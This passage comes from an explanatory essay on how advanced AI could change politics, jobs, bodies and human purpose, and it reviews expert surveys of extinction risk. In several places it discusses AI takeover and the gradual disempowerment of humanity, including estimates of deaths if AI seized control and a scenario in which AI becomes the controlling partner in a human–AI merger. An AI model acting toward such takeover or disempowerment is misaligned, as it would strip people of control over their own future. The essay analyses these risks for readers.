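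The industry gained little from its election spending. But according to Gage, political groups that favoured AI safety or were hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The election is therefore weak evidence about whether voters can beat a richer opponent, the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Politicians who expect superintelligence have also begun to act. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw it and to pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek an agreement on human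 oversight and the disclosure of risks when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

All this supports Jedlička's main point, since people are clearly not passive. But their resistance has not yet redirected AI, so it does not amount to a social singularity. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, but President Trump would have to sign it. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump keeps his veto and that analysts expect AI spending to remain robust in 2027. Some of the resistance may also have little to do with human control, since a voter who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may be content for a chatbot to write the town's budget.

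### Jobs and wages so far

Workers' share of income in the United States was 63.9% in early 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this is the lowest level since records began in 1947.

AI cannot have caused most of the fall in workers' share of U.S. national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at mostly 54% to 57% since 2010, so most of the drop came long before ChatGPT. The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that recent productivity gains also predate AI. The share has fallen by about a fifth since its peak of 66.2% in 1960, and voters could still defeat the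 AI industry in 40 of 41 local contests. A moderate fall evidently leaves people with plenty of power, but nobody has seen what happens when the share drops to 10%.

Job losses from AI have been small so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring, and it may include layoffs that companies blamed on AI but made for other reasons. Goldman's own model of industries affected by AI put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

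Against this, Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The two totals measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. The layoffs have not risen steadily. A separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

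Job losses from AI may be delayed until a recession, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman's research in August found that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Even if AI displaced one in 11 workers, the economy would still need the rest.

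These figures give no sign that AI is making people less economically important. But they would probably look much the same early on if Kulveit and colleagues were right. In their model, wages hold up until machines can do nearly everything, so a healthy labour market is less reassuring than it looks.

### Remedies and their weak points

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's influence, limiting AI's, and strengthening people's. They also want research into how a whole civilisation of people and machines could stay aligned with what people want. Sahoo proposes making parts of government slow on purpose. Each of their main proposals has a weakness:

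| Remedy | How it might help | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions | People get a warning while they can still act | There is no outside standard for how well a society serves people |
| Require human approval for critical decisions | People stay involved | Companies gain by finding ways round the rule |
| Tax AI's earnings and share out the money | People can still buy what they need | People come to depend on the state |
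| Give people AI delegates to argue for them | People can keep up with fast decisions | People have to trust the delegate, and may stop forming views of their own |
| Make democracy faster, more representative and more robust | Voters have more control of the state | So does anyone who can manipulate voters |
| Protect budgets for prevention and reserve some decisions for people | Human experts stay in practice | The government accepts waste and delay |

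Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One requires people to approve decisions and grows at 3% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows at 10%. After 20 years the second economy is 3.7 times as large as the first and can afford a much larger army. To keep its limits safely, the first country would need an international agreement or peaceful neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they think people can still do something about it.

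Keeping people involved will also become harder to justify as machines improve. A rule that only human judges may decide criminal cases does no harm while those judges make fewer mistakes than machines. Once machines make fewer, the rule will send some innocent people to prison, and its defenders will have to argue that keeping humans in practice is important enough to justify those convictions.

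## What would happen to bodies, work and purpose?

People may be reluctant to hand their work to machines, but they would eagerly take a medicine that kept them young. Some of the largest changes AI could make to human life would come from successes like this, where the machines work as intended and people are delighted with the results.

### Much longer lives

Curing individual diseases adds little to life expectancy. From about age 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved that risk at every age would therefore undo one doubling and add about eight years of life. Curing every cancer would add only about three years, because heart disease or dementia would soon kill many of the people it saved.

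Stopping ageing would lengthen life far more. If a woman's risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, about the level for a healthy 30-year-old, she would live for another 1,000 years on average. She would have an even chance of dying within 693 years, mostly from accidents and infections.

If people began living much longer within a few years, as Amodei thinks possible, institutions and customs would have little time to adapt. A pension scheme funded on the assumption that its members would die at 85 would go bankrupt. Marrying for life would mean committing to several centuries together, and people living under a healthy dictator could no longer wait for him to die. These are serious problems, but few people with a dying parent would consider them a reason to withhold life-extending treatment.

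### Cleverer people

Amodei considers changes to human biology possible, including higher intelligence. He hopes people will make such changes responsibly, but warns that efforts to make people smarter might also make them more unstable or power-seeking.

He doesn't explain how that would happen, but a company could plausibly miss a change in character. Researchers can test someone's memory in an afternoon, while a change in character might not show until the person is promoted ten years later. Suppose a treatment makes only 1 in 10,000 people dangerously hungry for power. A trial with 5,000 volunteers would probably include none of them. If a billion people then took it, about 100,000 would become dangerously hungry for power, and the treatment would also have made them cleverer.

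Raising intelligence doesn't always carry this danger. Iodised salt has protected the intelligence of millions of children, and nobody thinks it has made them tyrannical. But iodine corrects a deficiency, and so brings the brain closer to a state that evolution has tested. A treatment that took people far beyond the normal range would put the brain in a state that evolution hasn't tested.

*31 Laws of Fun* (2009) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would try changing people's surroundings before altering their minds, and would prefer small mental changes to big ones. He also thinks people should gain intelligence slowly enough to absorb it. This caution is sensible, because someone whose treatment has damaged her judgement must use the same judgement to notice the damage. But it would be hard for her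 to go slowly if her colleagues had all chosen faster enhancement.

### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil thinks people can keep up with machines by merging with them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its outer layers to remote computers. He expects the artificial part of each person's mind to then keep growing while the biological part stays the same size, expanding human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

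His best argument is that each step would feel ordinary. People already store phone numbers outside their heads, and a deaf person who gets a cochlear implant is still the same person. If the additions arrived gradually and shared someone's memories and aims, that person might experience the process as growing up.

This is less reassuring after twenty doublings, which would make her mind about a million times larger and leave her original brain doing around a millionth of the thinking. Whether she had become something greater or something else had grown around her would depend largely on what the rest of that mind was like. If a company could update the rest overnight, the company would control most of her mind.

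In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that becoming cyborgs might keep people useful outside work for longer, but would bring practical and ethical risks that make it less attractive than it first appears.

### Copying minds into software

A more drastic possibility is an "upload", a human mind running as software. Engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, work out what each part does, and run a model of it on a computer. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a perfect wiring diagram wouldn't be a running mind, because it would show the connections between cells but not the signals passing through them.

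If a copy of a patient's brain worked, it would remember lying down in the scanner and might sincerely believe it was the patient. But if the scan left her brain intact, she would go home and still die one day. Copying her could preserve her personality and jokes for people who loved her without doing anything for her. Some philosophers disagree and think survival involves only the right pattern of memories and character.

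Amodei says uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but finds some of the risks "disquieting". He does not list them, but they could include misuse by whoever held the file. That person could run a thousand copies of someone without her consent, or change a copy's speed so that a week in a locked room felt like an hour, or an hour felt like a week. Elections would also need new rules if candidates could copy their supporters before a vote.

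### Could humans and AI become one organism?

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether humans and AI could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual", a merger that might happen without anyone planning it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the paper.

Separate living things have combined in this way before. Two ancient microbes became the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, and single cells later joined to form bodies. In both cases, parts that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as part of the whole, as a liver cell does in a body.

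Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out what it would take for people and AI to do the same. Human–AI pairs would have to differ from one another, produce new pairs that resembled them, and do so at different rates. Natural selection could then act on the pair as a unit. Rainey describes three routes:

| Route | How it would work | Would the pair evolve as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
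| Lasting AI infrastructure | AI persists and improves without reproducing, and affects which people do well | No, though it would come close if people could only have children in conjunction with a particular AI |
| Independent AI lineages | AI systems copy themselves, vary and form partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners' reproductive interests became aligned |
| Inherited AI | Each child receives an AI derived from the ones its parents used | Yes, and Rainey considers this the clearest candidate |

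Today's chatbots broadly fit the first route. They influence people's choice of partner and career, and companies keep retraining them, but they do not have offspring. The third route needs surprisingly little technology. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that someone would only have to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

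Rainey supports the idea that a tool could become part of its maker by noting that living things have produced new evolving lineages from within themselves. Tasmanian devils, for example, suffer from a facial cancer that began in one animal's cells, spreads to others, and has been evolving separately ever since.

The worrying part of the argument is that humans might not be in charge. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes (a human one has 37 left). Rainey sees nothing in evolutionary theory that would guarantee humans the better position just because they came first. People might provide the energy and the babies while AI handled the information. Hochberg finds the prospect "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their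 autonomy in earlier mergers, which produced more stable organisms. Unlike mitochondria, though, people would have an opinion about their position.

Rainey calls this analysis speculative, and the slowness of the third route is a serious problem. Suppose 1% of families pass AI down to their children, and this gives them 5% more surviving children than other families in every generation. They would need about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to become half the population, and a useful device would spread much faster through sales. The AI would also have to stay recognisably the same from parent to child, but people today replace a model within months.

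Companies might evolve sooner. Rainey imagines a firm that stores its routines, training and decision rules in a portable AI system, which its owners copy to start similar firms. Competition would favour the systems that produced the most successful descendants. These firms might hire and keep the people who complied best with the AI, although employees could still resign, unlike cells in a body. This kind of evolution could happen within decades.

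Even if a human and an AI merged successfully, they might not become one mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to think as one. A beehive, for instance, reproduces as a unit, but it is far from obvious that it has thoughts of its own.

### Work that nobody needs

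People do some things because they need the result and others for their own sake. A father who bakes bread only because his children are hungry would be happy to have a loaf delivered, but if he bakes because he likes kneading dough, a delivered loaf wouldn't replace that. Most activities mix the two motives, and very capable machines would remove only the need for the result.

Past productivity gains have not ended work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25% less than in 1930. They have used most of the gain to spend more, partly to keep up with one another. If two billionaires each want the world's longest yacht, economic growth cannot satisfy both.

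Even if people always want more, though, that will not give anyone a job if machines can do every job better and more cheaply. Danaher would welcome this. In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, his first claim is that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, so society should hurry to automate it. This view has a lot of merit, because many people spend most of their waking hours obeying someone whose company they would not choose, because they need the money.

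The loss could go well beyond jobs. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which superintelligence has arrived safely, people have used it well, and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains Bostrom's distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which people have no jobs, and "deep redundancy", in which they have no practical reason to do anything else either. A person would not need to exercise or study if tiny robots could keep her fit while she slept and machines could edit a language into her brain. Even raising her own children might be a mistake if an AI nanny could do it better and would have flaws "in all the right ways", as Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* recounts.

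Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People get up because they have rent to pay and teeth to brush, and he wonders what would give their lives a shape without such needs. Calum Chace doubts that we would ever reach this point, since every problem people have solved has revealed several new ones. He may be right, but new problems would give people purpose only if people could still help solve them.

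### Is pleasure enough?

People in a solved world could at least enjoy themselves. Bostrom thinks critics dismiss this too quickly, because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress instead of someone overwhelmed by joy on a walk through the woods.

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a test of whether pleasure is all that matters. TheCollector's *Nozick's Experience Machine* reproduces his 1974 description of a machine that could make people feel they were "writing a great novel, or making a friend" while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. If only experiences matter, everyone should plug in for life. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they also care about actually doing things.

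*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* describes two surveys by the philosopher Dan Weijers. When he put Nozick's question to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. But some may have been afraid that the machine would break, or unwilling to abandon their families. To remove such distractions, Weijers wrote a version that asked what a stranger called Boris should choose. Of 82 people, 54.5% chose the machine for him.

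Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine that their present life was already a simulation. Of those told nothing about their real life, 46% wanted to stay in the simulation. De Brigard (2025) later argued in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that the answers point to a bias towards whatever life people already have.

If people cared only about pleasure, or always put reality first, their choices for Boris should have been nearly unanimous. The even split suggests that pleasure would be enough for some people and would disappoint others. The solved world also has an advantage over Nozick's machine. The machine's user has no friend and has not written a novel, but someone in a solved world could have a friend and know that the friend was real. They could also write a novel, even if they knew that nobody needed them to.

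### What could people do instead?

Bostrom next suggests that people invent goals. Golfers already do this when they decide to get a ball into 18 holes using only what he calls an inconvenient implement. Carrying the ball by hand would be much easier but would ruin the game. In a solved world, people could agree to climb a mountain or learn Greek without help from machines.

Danaher proposes a society built on this idea. He worries that automation outside work would undermine people's achievements, distract and manipulate them, and make the world harder to understand. He would therefore have people pursue their ambitions in "virtual" worlds, a term he uses broadly enough to include tabletop games played in person. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* lists the benefits he sees, including human agency and room for many ideas of utopia. Two people whose ambitions could not both succeed in the real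 world, such as founding a city and burning it down, could each succeed in separate games.

Yudkowsky accepts that challenge matters but doubts that a series of video games, however excellent, could add up to a life story. In his essay *High Challenge*, he imagines technological progress ending with people "staring at a screen that says 'YOU WIN', forever". He thinks a good future would replace drudgery with better challenges, so that people grow stronger over time, do more things for themselves, and live with lasting consequences.

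Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagree about refusing help. Bostrom thinks people can ignore an easier option, just as mountaineers today could hire a helicopter but would consider it cheating. Yudkowsky argues that an easier option makes a challenge feel less real even to people who never take it. Each seems right about some cases. The option of hiring a helicopter spoils few climbs, but it would be harder to spend six years on a cancer treatment when a machine could supply a better one within hours.

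Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* also raises doubts about sport. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, a contest would hold little suspense. According to the review, a better option is Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the machines' help is switched off. A climber who fell there would really die. The zone's managers would have to decide in advance what to do if a climber trapped in a crevasse shouted that she had changed her mind about going without help.

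People who live very long lives could grow bored with their hobbies. Bostrom suspects that a person might exhaust Shakespeare after some decades of study, but he is more confident that tea would stay enjoyable. Someone who drinks a little over two cups a day would reach her 162,330th cup on her 200th birthday, and it could be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

### Do people need to be needed?

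Amodei argues that people do not have to be the best at something to find purpose in it. Stories and projects they love can be enough, provided society stops tying their self-worth to the economic value they produce. Ordinary life supports his view, since people sing in choirs even though they can hear better singers on the radio, and grandmothers knit without having to compete with factories.

People may lose their sense of purpose if nobody needs what they do. Yudkowsky raises this problem in *Amputation of Destiny*, his essay on the Culture, a fictional civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live for about 400 years in luxury, while vastly intelligent machines called Minds run everything. The Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Yudkowsky compares the humans to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who go to war alongside a lion powerful enough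 to win without them. He thinks it would not help to give people small tasks that a Mind could do better almost instantly. He would keep superintelligences out of people's affairs while people grew more intelligent themselves, or create new people who did not mind being overshadowed.

One reader of the essay pointed out that, under the first plan, somebody among billions of people would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else, just as a Mind would. The second plan would not help people who already exist unless someone changed their desires too.

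Bostrom thinks people could still need one another even when no one needs their work. If a bride wants her brother to write the speech for her wedding, even a brilliant speech by a machine would not satisfy her. Her brother then has a real purpose that no machine can take over. Religious rituals and family traditions can work the same way. Bostrom also expects "quiet" reasons for action, such as honouring one's ancestors, to become easier to notice once urgent ones like hunger are gone, as stars appear after sunset.

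Philosophers disagree about whether people could live meaningful lives in a world where all practical problems had been solved. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people in such a world could hardly do. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that should not count. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a lack of meaning.

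### Evidence from people without needed work

The most discouraging evidence comes from studies of unemployment. In a 2009 review of several hundred studies, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. More free time doesn't necessarily lead to hobbies. When the only big factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that loans from the workers' library fell by about half over two years. But the villagers had also lost their wages, and some were going hungry. People in a solved world, by contrast, would be rich and would have no employed neighbours to envy.

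Retirement separates some of these causes. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans into retirement between 1984 and 2009. People who had been working stayed about as satisfied with their lives as before, while the long-term unemployed became substantially more satisfied. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, so the main change was that nobody expected them to have one any more. This helps Amodei's case, because it suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation, which could disappear. Still, a 20-year-old in a solved world would not have decades of useful work to look back on or grandchildren to look after, as many retired people do.

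Lottery winners show what people do when they no longer need the money. Swedish winners cut their annual earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or roughly $11,000 a year for a $1 million prize. A 2020 study of Swedish players found that large prizes raised people's satisfaction with their lives for more than a decade. But most winners kept working, and their work was still needed, so their experience is better evidence about the effects of wealth than about the effects of no longer being needed at work.

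Chess is the closest existing example of a world in which machines do everything better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anybody. People kept playing, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022. Crowds still follow human tournaments, where a player caught consulting a computer faces a ban. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, retired three years after losing to an AI in 2016, explaining that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

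The comparison with chess works well for other games, and probably for crafts and music. It works less well for nursing or farming, because people depend on nurses and farmers in a way they never depended on chess players. A retired nurse might enjoy chess very much and still miss caring for patients.

Some help from machines may be better than none. *Too much, too little, or just right?* reports that people who left a moderate share of a task to AI had a stronger sense of living worthwhile lives than those who left more or less. But this finding concerns today's tools, whose users still have something to contribute.

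Friendship is probably the hardest case to judge. On Clearer Thinking, the host Spencer Greenberg recalled a friend who said she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she no longer felt this way about all her friends. Bostrom wonders whether the preference for human company comes partly from upbringing. A small girl today wants her father to watch her do a cartwheel, and a more attentive robot would be no substitute, but a girl who had grown up with the robot might call for it first.

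## How likely do experts think these outcomes are?

Pinker objected that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, so researchers have also asked experts for probabilities. Their estimates for human extinction and similar disasters range from well under 1% to 95%. There are no known past cases of a species building superintelligence, so each estimate is a personal judgement. Readers need to know who made it and exactly what they were estimating.

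### What 2,778 AI researchers thought in 2023

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The researchers asked everyone to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

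Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but few were sure. Among these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Among all respondents, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% put the chance at 10% or more.

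Grace and colleagues also gave each person one of three questions, picked at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What would cause it | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

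Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like this one may therefore mean very little.

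The answers are also three years old. When people took the survey in 2023, ChatGPT had been out for less than a year, and they had not seen AI write most of a leading laboratory's code. Grace's group ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon", but none seem to have appeared since.

### Did the survey exaggerate the danger?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects complaints about the survey from several AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told people to assume high-level machine intelligence, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the question with five outcomes, but the three questions in the table do not contain that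 assumption, and their medians were similar.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen or what the AI would be able to do. This objection is harder to answer, because respondents may have been imagining different scenarios, and an average of their answers would not show this.

Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that people who get little email, or are keen to have their voices heard, are more likely to reply.

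People worried about AI were probably not heavily overrepresented in the survey. AI Impacts explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the organisers paid people to reply. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Respondents who said they had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

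However, only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Even on the extreme assumption that all the others believed the danger was zero, more than 1,000 researchers, or about 6% of the whole group (38% of 15%), would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The estimates may still be inaccurate. Dietterich doubts that many respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and Grace agrees that people should treat the numbers as rough guesses. She thinks they are still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. That seems right. The survey is decent evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

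### What researchers mention without prompting

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, dislike asking researchers for predictions. Their team at University College London instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected 4,260 usable surveys in June and July 2024, 3,718 of which included a response to that question.

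Malicious use came up most often (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, and 1.0% mentioned the loss of human agency or meaning, which O'Donovan and colleagues called "disempowerment". One could reasonably add the answers about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%), for a total of at most 12%, since one answer could fall under up to three headings.

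O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, whose dangers come from the people who use it. But their result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 3.4% figure counts only the researchers who put extinction first among their worries, so others may also take it seriously.

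The final data for this survey cover 4,260 people, about 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. The stated response rate of 7.6% is higher and matches the number who started the survey.

### Why the estimates differ so much

People who go to an event about a danger tend to be worried about it already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of Grace's first question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median.

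Leaders in AI safety fall somewhere in between. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, organisers asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, and one person said most of their estimate came from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. High estimates are unsurprising from this group, because many of them chose their careers believing the danger was large.

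The lowest figures come from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts in the same study gave 3%. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions settled within a few years, such as who would win an election, and they may not be as good at predicting extinction.

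| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | About 50% |

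*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 10% was the median answer when 241 models from 33 developers were asked the researchers' question. Since the models learned from text that people wrote, their answers are better evidence of what people have been writing than of the danger.

The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of people asked. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. Someone who says "5%" may only mean that the outcome is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

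Individual experts attach different conditions to their numbers. Many people first heard such numbers in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) report these estimates:

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
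|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel Prize winner | 10% to 20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

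Hubinger's figure looks close to Hinton's, but a 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without a stated period and set of assumptions. By that standard, we can learn little from several of the numbers in the table except that the person who gave each one is worried.

### One number for two different futures

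Grace's questions combine extinction and permanent disempowerment, which makes sense for philosophers, who count both as existential catastrophes. But the answers don't distinguish a future with no people from one in which eight billion people have permanently lost control. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one thinks there is a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that people live on without power, and the other thinks the reverse.

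The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of the people alive would die. On that view, a 10% chance of a takeover would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction and a 7.5% chance that at least some people survive under AI control. Many of the futures with survivors would still begin with an enormous number of deaths.

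People also disagree about what counts as disempowerment. One of the safety leaders who answered in February would not call it disempowerment if humans as we know them were gone but human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another asked how much control most of us have even today over what we spend our time on.

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Of these respondents, 79% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 47% for automation that left most people economically powerless. The fewest respondents chose "extreme" for automation that made it hard to find meaning in life, but more than 30% still chose one of the top two answers. These percentages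 are not probabilities, since a respondent might be very concerned about a development because it is likely, because it would be dreadful, or both.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives probabilities for separate dangers. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas if current trends continued. With practical safeguards, the chance stayed above 10% in five areas, including the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A single very bad hurricane can cost that much, and people could stay in charge after an economic loss of this size.

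### How people themselves might change by 2035

Most of the surveys concern disasters. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) instead covers how living with AI might change people's characters and abilities. The centre, which belongs to Elon University in North Carolina, put its questions to 301 technology experts between December 2024 and February 2025. For each of twelve traits, it asked whether the change by 2035 would be mostly bad or mostly good:

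| Trait | More negative change | More positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to think deeply | 50% | 21% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% | 12% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% |
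| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36% | 27% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% |

The other experts expected an even mix of good and bad, expected little change, or gave no answer. About 61% thought the overall change would be at least "deep and meaningful". When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about the essence of being human, 50% expected about equal good and harm, 23% expected mostly harm, and 16% expected mostly good.

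The experts were a chosen group, and the figures count their opinions without measuring how far any trait would change. The figures also concern AI over the next decade, whether or not it becomes superintelligent. The experts expected people to become more curious and creative, but worse at dealing with one another and less sure of themselves.

Ordinary Americans were gloomier. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Poll* (2025), more of them expected harm than good for each of the twelve traits, including curiosity. For social and emotional intelligence, 55% expected harm and 9% expected good. The polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,005 adults in July 2025 from a panel it had recruited at random, so the result probably reflects public opinion fairly well.

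One of the experts, the AI ethicist Nell Watson, has a similar worry about natural impulses. She fears that artificial experiences "could override natural human drives and relationships" because they would be more appealing than the real thing. Biologists call such things supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck more eagerly at a thin red stick with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. Watson's examples include virtual children who offer the rewards of caring for someone without the difficulties, so people might choose not to have babies even if no machine forbade it.

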